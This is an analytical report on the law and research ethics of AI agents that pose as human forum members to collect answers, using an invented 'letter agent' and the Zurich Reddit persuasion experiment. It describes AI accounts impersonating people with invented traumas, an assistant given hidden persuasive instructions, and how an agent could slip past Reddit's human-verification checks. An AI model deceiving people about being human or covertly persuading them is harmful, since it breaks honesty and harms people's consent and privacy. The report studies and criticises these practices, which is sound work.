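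The FTC amended its children's privacy rule (COPPA) in 2025, and most of the changes have been binding since April 2026. Companies can't keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent to disclose the data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. A parent's consent to a child using a forum would therefore not allow the forum to give the child's answers to a third party for AI training.

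COPPA does not cover teenagers, but California requires opt-in consent to sell the data of anyone under 16. In September 2026, a House subcommittee advanced a bill on parental consent, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). The bill is separate from COPPA's existing consent requirement.

### Whether federal law will replace state law

A federal privacy law could simplify these rules or weaken them. Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026 as a single national standard, but Democrats objected to overriding stronger state protections. Quinlan quotes a privacy expert who called the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year "vanishingly small".

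Separate proposals would override state *AI* laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one from the House, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one from the Senate. The final wording of each would determine whether it affects privacy laws that also apply to AI companies.

In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argues that the FTC Act implicitly overrides state laws that conflict with it, and gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) responds that Section 5 of the Act doesn't expressly override any state law, and that state consumer laws stand unless a company can't obey both them and the Act. The proposal concerns state laws that make companies alter their models' outputs, which a state law on keeping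 private messages doesn't do.

### What platforms require of bots and researchers

Reddit said the Zurich experiment broke its user agreement and site-wide rules as well as the forum's own rules, 404 Media reported. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) lists four measures on bots that Reddit announced on 25 March 2026: an "[App]" label for permitted automated accounts, continued removal of spam, checks on suspicious accounts, and better tools for reporting bots.

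Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that developers register an account to get the label, which has appeared on profiles since 31 March. According to Social Media Today, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was that "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not". If the invented forum were on Reddit, an unlabelled account run by the letter agent would defeat that aim even where no disclosure law applied.

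Reddit's verification checks might not catch this. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit uses them only in rare cases, when an account shows signs of automation, and may restrict accounts that fail. Methods such as Face ID and passkeys can show that a human is at the device, but not that the human writes the posts, so an employee could pass the check and then let the agent continue. CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity* reports that Reddit has no site-wide limit on AI-assisted writing and largely leaves the matter to individual communities. An employee who posted AI-written letters from her own account might therefore break one forum's rules but not another's.

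The terms of Reddit's official data interface don't allow developers to train AI models on users' content without the express permission of the rights holders, who are often the users themselves. Researchers have to apply for access to the interface. X's developer rules require a bot account to state what it is and who is responsible for it, and they prohibit using X's content to train foundation models.

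Bluesky is technically much more open than the large closed platforms. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that researchers can run experiments there by changing feeds or apps without negotiating access case by case. The closed platforms, they say, run many undisclosed experiments themselves but cooperate with few outsiders. Their complaint about unequal access is fair, but it doesn't justify posing as a member. Bluesky's guidance for developers is still that bots should interact only with people who have tagged them.

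### Who can enforce the rules, and what permission covers

Moderators can remove the agent's posts and ban it from their forum. The platform can close its accounts, cut off its data access and sue for breach of contract. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had trained models on users' posts without permission. But in 2024 a federal judge dismissed X's contract claims against the data company Bright Data, partly because copyright law leaves control of posts to the users who wrote them rather than to X.

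The 800 respondents would find it hard to enforce the platform's terms themselves, because those terms are mainly promises between the platform and each account holder. They can complain to the platform, but it may prefer to settle with the operator or sell it a licence. A ban on undisclosed bots can still help the respondents show that the operator misled them, because it gives a forum's members good reason to believe they are talking to people.

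If the platform had approved the letter agent in advance, the operator would not be breaking the platform's rules, but it would still lack the respondents' consent. A platform can decide who may hold an account and can license the posts its users have let it license, but it can't consent on the woman's behalf to her telling an operator about her depression. California's definition of consent expressly excludes acceptance of broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters. Moderators can't consent for individual members either, although asking the moderators first would show more respect for the forum.

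### Sorting the 800 answers

The groups below overlap, since a child can answer in private and any answer can mention health.

| Answers | Privacy and recording law | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|
| 680 public | Usually exempt from state privacy law; little wiretap risk | Rules on bots, data access and training apply |
| 120 private | State privacy law may apply to a large enough company; the operator is probably a party, but the model's host may not be | The same rules apply, and a licence for public posts doesn't cover private messages |
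| 60 that mention health | Stricter state rules may apply to the private ones | A forum may have further rules on sensitive topics |
| Any from children under 13 | COPPA may require a parent's consent, in public or private | Many platforms bar children under 13 |

The FTC Act could apply to every row, because its test concerns the deception and not where people replied.

An operator would have trouble sorting the private answers further by state, because usernames rarely reveal where someone lives. It could try to infer people's locations from old posts, but that would mean profiling the people whose privacy it was trying to protect. It would be safer to apply the strictest plausible state rule to all 120 private messages.

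## Whether an ethics board could approve the deception

An operator that complies with privacy law and the forum's rules may still violate the standards that researchers set for studies of people. At American universities, an institutional review board (IRB) applies those standards before a study starts. Research ethics committees do similar work elsewhere. Suppose a federally funded university team, rather than a company, wanted to run the agent in the invented example. The board would have to decide whether the team may study 800 people without their knowledge or consent.

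### What the Belmont Report allows

American boards work from the Belmont Report of 1979, which a national commission wrote after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, whose doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The report, reproduced on the Department of Health and Human Services page *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those less able to do so, beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking benefit, and justice means distributing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

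Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, but the commission accepted that some studies would fail if participants knew everything. It allowed researchers to withhold information on three conditions:

- Withholding it is truly necessary for the research.
- The participants face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal.
- There is an adequate plan for debriefing them, when appropriate, and for sharing the results.

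The commission also warned against confusing a disclosure that would invalidate a study with one that would merely inconvenience the researcher. If an agent that disclosed it was an AI would need three more weeks to collect 800 answers, the disclosure would only inconvenience the researcher.

These conditions fit best when people know they are in a study. The commission thought it was often sufficient to tell participants that some features would stay hidden until the end. It also wanted researchers to answer direct questions about the research truthfully, but the 800 don't know there is a study to ask about. If one of them did ask the agent whether this was research, the agent would have to say yes.

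The principle of justice also counts against the choice of forum. The commission criticised researchers who pick people for being easy to reach or manipulate, and members of an advice forum are easy to reach and inclined to help.

### When an answer makes someone a human subject

The Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share, puts these principles into law. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains. Interaction includes communication.

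All 800 respondents are therefore probably human subjects, including the 680 who answered in public. If the team had only copied old public threads, it would not have interacted with anyone, and the posts would usually not count as private information. A board is unlikely to accept the objection that the agent, not an investigator, communicated with the respondents, because researchers could then avoid review by automating their interviews.

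The team could argue more convincingly from the words "about whom", by saying that the answers are about two letters and not about the people who judged them. In a similar case in 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud University sent websites automated emails from invented members of the public, asking how the sites handled privacy requests. Princeton's board had concluded that this was not human subjects research, but some recipients ran small personal sites and feared legal action. *Beyond the Individual* (Zent, Yong and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as a case in which a board and the affected community understood "human subjects" differently, and trust broke down. The argument is weaker for the letter study, which measures people's preferences and in which many people explain their choice with a story from their lives.

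### Why the study is not exempt

The Common Rule exempts some low-risk research from full review. One exemption covers studies that consist only of surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour. A study qualifies if its records don't readily identify anyone, if disclosing the answers couldn't damage people's reputation or job prospects, or if a board has carried out a limited privacy review. This exemption doesn't mention deception. A team that asked the bare question and recorded only "A" or "B" could try to use it.

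The invented brother makes the exemption harder to get. Manipulating someone's environment for research counts as an intervention, so a study that does this is no longer only a survey. The exemption also excludes surveys of children, and the team can't tell a respondent's age from a username.

Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which must be brief, harmless and painless, and unlikely to offend or embarrass. Participants must agree in advance. Researchers who plan to deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose must first tell them that they will be unaware of it or misled about it, and get their agreement to that too.

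An advisory committee's recommendations, published by HHS (2017), include one example that qualifies for this exemption and one that doesn't. In the first, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey after their meal and are told that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. They don't know that it compares tipping policies. In the second, researchers secretly change the timing of a pedestrian signal and film people crossing. This doesn't qualify because nobody has agreed to take part. The letter study resembles the pedestrian study, so it can't use the exemption, however harmless the question is.

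The exemption for secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose, may create a loophole. Suppose a company gathers the 800 answers for its product and later gives them to a university. The university could study 680 of them without consent because they are publicly available. It could also use the private ones if its researchers recorded them without identifying details and promised not to contact or re-identify anyone. A board that checks only whether the study fits the exemption might never learn how the company got the answers. If the university team had arranged the collection itself, it would be hard to argue that its use was secondary.

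### Professional codes, and whom they bind

Psychologists have a stricter rule on deception. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code permits deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

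The Association of Internet Researchers' 2020 guidelines give researchers questions to consider at each stage of a project instead of fixed rules. They are based on the view that researchers owe more protection to people who are more vulnerable. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) notes that the guidelines also recognise how hard it is to debrief people in large or anonymous online studies. Zent and colleagues criticise the guidelines because researchers developed them among themselves, without involving online communities.

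The market research code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, an industry association, comes closest to covering what the letter company is doing. Under its 2016 edition, researchers must identify themselves promptly, and participation must be voluntary and based on information that is adequate and not misleading. An agent posing as a forum member breaks both rules. The industry accepts mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as customers, but mystery shoppers test a service that a business already offers to the public.

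Many operators are not bound by any of these rules. The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, although some universities apply it to all their research. The psychologists' code binds members of their association, and the market research code binds members of ESOMAR and of associations that have adopted it. The internet researchers' guidelines are not binding. A privately funded start-up that belongs to none of these bodies does not need a board's approval unless state law requires it, as in Maryland, which applies the federal rules to all human subjects research there.

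In 2014, researchers at Facebook and Cornell published an experiment on emotions. Facebook had manipulated the feeds of more than 689,000 users, as Alpert and Adams recall. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes, and the Common Rule did not bind Facebook. A letter company could work with a university in the same way.

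### The letter study and the five waiver conditions

Without an exemption, the university team needs a waiver of consent. The board can grant one only if it finds, and documents, that the study meets all five conditions in the Common Rule.

The risk must be minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations and tests. Choosing between two letters easily meets that standard. A board should be wary of accepting the deception as an everyday risk just because strangers on the internet lie to people every day. The more serious risks come from what respondents volunteer. Sixty of the 800 mention their health, and the agent's log stores those details next to their usernames. In private, the agent may also be talking to someone in distress, with no researcher present. The public question probably meets the condition, but the private conversations don't unless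 the team limits what the agent may ask and has a person ready to step in.

The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. If the team wants to know which letter is better, it can ask people openly, so the study doesn't meet this requirement. If it wants to know how people advise someone they take for a human peer, telling them they are talking to an AI would change what it is measuring, so the team has a real argument for the waiver. It would still have to explain why it couldn't recruit people who agree to be misled.

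The participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) consented beforehand, talked to an agent without knowing its incentive, and got a full explanation at the end of the session.

Other researchers have studied AI persuasion without hiding the AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented, knew they were talking to an AI, and received corrections before leaving if it had argued for a conspiracy theory. Technical difficulty is also no longer much of a reason to avoid this approach. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a free tool that puts an AI chat window inside an ordinary online survey, with a hosted version that researchers can use without running a server. The letter study as planned therefore fails on practicability,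 though a narrower study of how people treat supposed peers might pass.

If the team uses identifiable private information, it must show that it couldn't practicably do the research without the identifying details. Counting 440 votes for letter A requires no usernames, so the log of full messages fails this requirement. But if the team deleted every username immediately, it would no longer know whom to debrief. It could keep the usernames in a separate list and destroy it after contacting everyone.

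The waiver must not adversely affect the respondents' rights and welfare. This has to mean interests other than informed consent, such as privacy, legal rights and perhaps not having one's sympathy exploited, because every waiver removes informed consent and no study could pass otherwise. The bare question in a public thread could pass. The invented brother is harder to defend, and private advice about illness fails, because people disclosed it only to help someone who doesn't exist.

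Finally, the team must give people further information afterwards whenever that is appropriate. It is clearly appropriate here, and the agent can reach every respondent through the forum. This is the easiest condition to meet, provided that the plan includes these follow-up messages and someone pays for the time to answer replies.

A board should therefore refuse the study as planned. It might approve a version that asks a bare question, uses only public answers, stores no stories and messages everyone afterwards. The team would also have to be studying how people treat peers, and show that volunteers would not be suitable. Product teams would gain little from that version, since they mostly want to know which letter to send.

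If an agent has already collected answers on its own initiative, an ethics board cannot approve the collection retroactively. The Common Rule requires board approval before covered research begins, so the board could only decide whether researchers may use the answers from then on.

### The Zurich study under the same conditions

The Zurich experiment was a Swiss university project, so the Common Rule did not govern it, but the rule's conditions are still a useful test. The study would probably fail the minimal-risk condition, because accounts posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse survivor could mislead someone who needed help. It would also have trouble meeting the condition on rights and welfare, because the software guessed members' ethnicity and politics from their posting histories.

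Identifiability is harder to decide. Personalized replies require information about a particular person, so the team could defend using it for that condition of the experiment, but not for the generic replies. On practicability, Alpert and Adams point out that OpenAI had run a similar study by recruiting people to rate arguments, using posts from the same forum. The Zurich team could correctly answer that paid raters differ from people defending their own opinions, but that difference doesn't show that the team needed to give its accounts invented traumas.

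With an American board, the researchers would also have had to report the switch to personalized arguments. Such a board's procedures must ensure that researchers report proposed changes promptly and follow the approved plan until the board approves the changes, except to remove an immediate danger.

### A milder case: awards from people and bots

The Reddit awards experiment is much harder to judge. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, researchers with ethical approval from the London School of Economics gave $1 awards to posts and comments in 12 general-interest forums between April 2025 and January 2026. Some of the accounts giving awards looked like ordinary people's, and others announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each award came with one of four reasons: the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or a lottery win. The two account types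 and four reasons, plus a control group that got nothing, made nine conditions, with 263 to 275 observations in each and 2,442 in total.

The researchers hid that the "human" accounts were automated. They also misled people about the praise, which the software assigned at random, so an account might have congratulated someone on their empathy when they had written a tip about saving money.

Awards did not make people more active. After a lottery award from a bot, recipients wrote fewer and shorter contributions than the control group. People whom a "human" account had praised for their morality got more votes on their later contributions, but that effect disappears under stricter statistical tests. The researchers had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected results, so the drop after bot lotteries could also be due to chance. The clearest finding is that recipients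 were more likely to reply privately to an apparent person than to an apparent bot.

The experiment is relevant to the letter agent because people replied with private thank-you messages to someone they thought was a fellow member, and the researchers downloaded those messages. The researchers also downloaded each recipient's activity history and the surrounding threads, which contained posts by people who had received no award.

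A board could reasonably approve this deception. The researchers excluded forums about politics, mental health and self-help, screened out posts about trauma or serious illness, and gave people awards that were mildly pleasant to receive. They decided against collecting more data because the awards seemed to bring no benefit. They didn't seek consent because they wanted realistic reactions. That reason is also plausible, since people will probably respond differently to praise if they know it is part of a study.

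Another board might object to how the researchers gave the awards. Reddit's official interface no longer allowed automatic awards, so the researchers used software that operated the website as a human visitor would. Reddit restricted two of the "human" accounts after six months. A board that cares about platform rules would want to know whether Reddit had agreed to this.

The weakest part is the plan to debrief people through a single post on publication, in r/all, a feed of popular posts from across Reddit. The researchers had already sent each recipient a message with the award, so they could probably have sent a second one, with a reminder for anyone who had forgotten the award. The psychologists' standard, which may not have bound this team, required the explanation by the end of data collection.

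### The case for covert studies

The best argument for covert research is that some facts about human behaviour can't be learned any other way. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Few employers would have revealed this in a survey, and asking for their consent would have ruined the experiment. Social scientists have run field experiments of this kind for decades, usually with little burden on each person.

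Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that laboratory studies give researchers control but lack realism, while simulations often rest on untestable assumptions. Platforms already run undisclosed experiments. If only academics have to ask permission, companies and propagandists may learn far more than the public about how people respond to machines that pose as humans.

Deception is also easier to justify when its targets are doing harm. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes an automated system that poses as a potential victim and talks to scammers. The researchers asked a review board to waive consent and approve the deception. They argued that the study was strongly in the interests of the many people whom scammers rob. Their system also waited for others to make contact, so that it would rarely deceive an innocent person.

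The letter agent has few of these advantages. It approaches innocent people, who would probably tell an honest researcher which letter they prefer. Realism is a good reason to use deception in a study of covert AI accounts, but most questions that an operator might ask on a forum are about other subjects.

### The case against them

Covert studies take away people's chance to refuse, and low risk doesn't make up for that. Someone who fears no harm may still not want to do unpaid work for a laboratory or discuss a family quarrel with a machine. The Belmont principle of respect for persons protects that choice even when the person would have been safe.

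The damage can also spread beyond the people in the study. *PeerPen* (2026) examines an AI writing aid for people who answer posts in online mental health communities. Participants expected an "authorship spillover effect", in which others who knew the tool existed would start doubting every comment, including those written without it. They were predicting the effects of a tool that helps human writers, not reporting what happened on a forum after a covert study. Still, an agent that pretends to be a person gives members a stronger reason for suspicion than a writing aid does.

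Ethics boards are poorly placed to weigh harm to a forum as a whole. Under the Common Rule, they must consider risks to subjects, but most members of an advice forum never answer the agent. Boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore approve 50 small studies of the same forum, each nearly harmless to its own respondents, without considering whether the forum could survive all 50.

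University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux project to test whether its volunteer reviewers would notice. When this became known in 2021, a leading Linux maintainer banned contributions from the whole university, including those from researchers who had deceived nobody.

### Asking the community

One proposed remedy is to ask the community as well as, or sometimes instead of, its individual members. Zent and colleagues held nine workshops with people from Wikipedia, the history forum r/AskHistorians, the health-journal site CaringBridge, and the addiction-recovery site InTheRooms. Participants judged research largely by whether it helped or hindered the community's purpose. On an advice forum, that purpose is helping people, and a fake request takes up help that a real member could have received.

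Their framework, FACTORS, gives researchers four jobs:

- teaching, which includes learning the community's norms before starting;
- overseeing, so that someone checks the study against the community's rules;
- reciprocating, by returning something of value;
- sustaining, so that the study doesn't drain the community's resources.

Community consent can work in practice. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports an experiment in which every community had sought out the study and agreed to take part. But moderators had an obvious reason to want the tool it tested, which was meant to help users follow forum rules. It is less clear how many moderators would agree to let researchers deceive their members.

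Forum moderators are often unelected volunteers, and they can't consent for individual members. Sen and colleagues accept this. They recommend getting approval from a platform, administrator or moderator when individual consent is impossible, but not as a substitute for the researchers' other duties. They also recommend public notice and an easy way to opt out where possible. The letter team could announce that some posts over the next six months may belong to a study, and let members opt out. Members would become somewhat more suspicious, but they wouldn't know which posts belonged to the study.

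Another objection is that communities could block research they need. A forum that organises harassment would never approve a study of harassment. Zent and colleagues say their framework is better suited to research that shares a community's values than to cases of fundamental conflict. In such a case, an independent board could overrule the refusal if the public interest was strong enough and the researchers explained why. This exception would not cover an advice forum that merely refuses a post involving a fictional brother.

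*How Far Did They Go?* goes further than consultation.

*How Far Did They Go?* suggests in its ethics statement that future guidelines may need an explicit ban on impersonating identities in places where people deliberate, along with rules on disclosing AI authorship. A ban would spare moderators from judging each invented biography, but it would also rule out some studies that a community might accept.

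### Social challenge studies

Medical researchers sometimes infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues call the online equivalent a "social challenge study", meaning research that deliberately exposes people or groups to a structured risk, such as deception or loss of privacy. The Zurich experiment and the letter study both fit this definition.

They want to apply the standards of medical trials. Researchers would show that no alternative provides equivalent knowledge, use the lowest exposure that still produces a result, watch for harm during the study, and follow up with people afterwards. For the letter agent, a low exposure might mean one post in one forum, with no private conversations and no story about a brother.

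Even ordinary surveys can have measurable side effects. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan (2023), in which answering 18 questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The researchers found this effect only because they surveyed the same people again weeks later. Adding a conventional explanation as an alternative to agreeing or disagreeing was a small change, but it removed most of the effect.

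Volunteers in medical challenge trials know that they will be infected. Their consent is a large part of what makes the trials acceptable, so the comparison could hurt the case for covert studies more than it helps. Sen and colleagues reply that they are borrowing only a way of reasoning about deliberate exposure, and that researchers still need either consent or a justified waiver. That is sensible, but it means that calling something a social challenge study can't justify deception by itself.

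The medical comparison also fails on dosage and screening. A doctor can measure a dose of virus and turn away a volunteer with a weak heart, but there is no unit for measuring deception, and Sen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know what a "healthy" participant would be online. The letter agent can't screen people before they read its post, and those who have lost touch with a brother of their own may be the most likely to answer.

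## Ways to get the answers with consent

In experiments, knowing that an AI is asking changes some behaviour, usually by a modest amount, but hardly changes other behaviour. This weakens the main defence of asking covertly, which is that people answer differently once they know. Researchers therefore don't always have to deceive people to get useful answers. They can also hide one aspect of a study from people who have agreed to take part, which is often realistic enough.

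### Whether people cooperate less with an AI

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports on 698 people who played at least 50 rounds with another person or a bot. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real people did. When players believed their partner was a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, which cancelled the advantage. The researchers told another 190 people they would do better if they treated the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

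Those bots chose their moves with an algorithm, not a language model. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a similar drop with ChatGPT. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. When people knew ChatGPT was deciding, the share who trusted the other player fell from 74% to 62%, and the share who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. But people who knew only that ChatGPT *might* be deciding behaved much as they did toward humans. This weakens the case for secrecy, because it suggests researchers could warn people that some accounts they meet are AI without changing their behaviour much. But such a vague warning would not meet the legal duty to disclose where it applies.

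The penalty can also disappear when people can talk to the AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. Without chat, people cooperated with it in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with a human, though that gap was of borderline significance and faded in later games. Nobody played against a human without chatting, so the experiment can't show whether there would have been a penalty without chat.

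How an AI behaves also affects whether people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played a game in which they exchanged messages with partners before each round. They cooperated about as much with an openly identified AI that balanced its own interest against the common one as with other people (a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, not significant). They cooperated clearly less with an AI that always tried to help them (0.52 standard deviations), apparently because some people exploited it. The main results were the same when the researchers didn't tell players what their partners were.

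In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 participants in groups of three people and a bot, and asked them how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. Calling the bot an AI instead of a human had no detectable effect on people's contributions, and any effect was smaller than five tokens. However, players saw only the group's total, while forum members can see who wrote what.

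How people treat AI can also vary by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States who had played the same games without communicating. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans, but the Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans.

### Whether people write less, or less candidly

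Advice on a family letter differs from a game for money, and the closest experiment to it is Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. University students recruited in Germany spent 15 minutes answering personal questions and reading a partner's answers to the same questions. The researchers had prepared the partners' answers, some with a language model and some from real people. They told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who or what had written the answers.

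Among the 334 people in this comparison, those who believed they were talking to an AI wrote 182 words on average, about 8% fewer than the others, who averaged 198. They also felt somewhat less close to their partner, but their answers were just as personal, measured by the proportion of words about themselves, emotions and other people. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter replies as a sign of lower motivation, which is plausible, but this part of the analysis was exploratory.

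The same research also compared people who all thought their partner was human, and those who read AI-written answers revealed more about themselves. The AI's fictional students had revealed more too, and people seem to have responded in kind. A moving story from the letter agent about its invented brother might therefore draw out more health details like those in 60 of the answers, and health details are the hardest to keep lawfully.

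Telling people they are talking to an AI may even make some answers franker. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people who answered follow-up questions about sensitive topics such as money and crime said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one. This is thin evidence, because people who feel comfortable aren't necessarily honest, and only six people in the second round preferred the AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggested that people might be franker with a machine because nobody loses face when they criticize it. For example, someone might tell an AI that both letters are terrible, but spare the feelings of a man with an estranged brother who asked the same question.

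### What the experiments leave open

These experiments recruited people who had agreed to take part, usually for pay, so they can't show how many forum members would ignore a question from an AI. Quite a few probably would, since people in the Reddit awards experiment were more likely to reply privately to an apparent person than to an apparent bot. The people who do answer an AI may also differ from those who don't.

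None of the experiments asked people for a simple choice between two texts, either. Ash, Lou and Song (2024) registered a trial that comes fairly close, *AI and Online Interactions*. They planned to ask 1,000 people to write something for either a pool of human texts or one that mixed human and AI texts, and to measure their effort. The registry lists no results.

For the letter company, the important figure is the 55% who prefer letter A. Disclosure could make everyone write less, or halve the number of answers, without changing that percentage. It would change the percentage only if it affected supporters of one letter more than supporters of the other, which might happen if letter A sounded more like something an AI would write. An operator who claims that secrecy was necessary should therefore be able to explain why disclosure would favour one letter, since people ignoring bots would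 only make the collection take longer.

Telling people the AI's purpose may have more effect than telling them that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed public policy with a chatbot. Of those who saw no AI label, 98% still knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so a label could add little. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did make it less persuasive. They also exchanged more messages with it, so the disclosure hadn't put them off talking. Forum members might similarly care less about talking to an AI than about a company training a model on their advice, which would be a reason to tell them about the training.

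### An AI interviewer that says what it is

The simplest alternative is for the agent to ask the same question openly. It says that it is an AI, names the company, explains that the answers may be used to train a model, and asks whether the person agrees. It then shows the two letters in random order, records the choice, and asks one or two follow-up questions. Anyone who doesn't want to answer can leave, and the company keeps a record of the wording each person saw.

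People seem to accept interviewers they know are AIs. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew that their interviewer was an AI rated it polite, clear and impartial, and gave it a lower but still positive rating for compassion. But high ratings don't show that the answers were good. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) makes this point about its own questionnaire, which measured participants' comfort and convenience but not the depth or accuracy of their answers. The study also had no comparison group with human interviewers.

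The main drawback is probably shorter answers. If the 8% drop found by Kleinert and colleagues held for the letters, the company would need only about 70 more respondents to collect as many words as from 800 people who believed they were talking to a person. It is harder to judge how much worse the follow-up questions would be. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive topics but not for studies that depend on complex probing or on recognising emotion. Language models have improved considerably since then, but an interview about a broken family relationship may need both.

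This design fails if the people willing to talk to an AI have unusual taste in letters, or if the agent departs from its script, for instance by inventing a brother when someone asks the reason for its questions.

### A panel that agrees to be misled

Sometimes researchers are studying the belief that the asker is human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues pointed out that a machine can't ask for permission to pass as human, because the request would reveal that it is a machine. They concluded that people would have to agree to a general policy of being deceived. Within a single study, researchers can similarly ask participants for permission to deceive them before the deception starts, without saying what it will be.

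This is called authorised deception, and *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* defends it as a way to respect participants even while misleading them. The bioethicists Dave Wendler and Franklin Miller wrote a model consent statement, which *Honesty in Human Subject Research* reproduces. It tells people that:

- the researchers have deliberately misdescribed, or left out, some aspects of the study;
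- the study needs this deception;
- an independent ethics panel has found that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately;
- a researcher will explain the deception at the end.

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* compares this with a drug study whose consent form said only that some information "may be inaccurate". The paper considers that wording too weak. "May be" leaves people free to assume everything is true.

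For the letter study, the team could build a small mock forum, recruit a panel to try it, and have an AI account ask for help with a brother. Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, recruiting 2,282 American adults to test a new social network called Spark Social. Participants downloaded an app and spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate with AI bots they took to be other users. Each person earned $7.50, with a possible $1 bonus. At that rate, 800 people would cost the letter team at least $6,000, plus recruitment fees. The team would need to add Wendler and Miller's wording to the consent form and explain the bots to participants afterwards.

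This approach is less realistic because people know they are in a study and may suspect a trick. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* says that participants will try to guess what the researchers have misdescribed, with unpredictable effects on the results. It adds that telling people they may be misled could make some of them anxious, and that an ethics panel can't foresee every objection because different people mind different things. Someone who has lost touch with a brother might object to being misled about whether a study concerns family conflict, but accept being misled about almost anything else. The team could reduce that problem by telling people the topic, even if it conceals who is asking.

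### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a large experiment published in November 2026, shows how much researchers can conceal from people who have agreed to take part. Political scientists at Columbia and Yale built an AI assistant resembling ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants knew they were using an AI, and before they joined, the researchers told them how long the study would last, what it would pay, how to get started, and that they might encounter persuasive information.

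They did not know that some assistants had confidential instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant that argued against their existing view of UBI, in a sentence or two, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
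- 1,106 people had an ordinary assistant throughout.
- 632 people had an ordinary assistant, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The hidden arguments shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If UBI had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have meant a change of roughly 1 percentage point, and the open conversation roughly 21.

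Much of the gap arose because the assistant had few chances to bring up UBI. It mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the hidden arguments reached, presumably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

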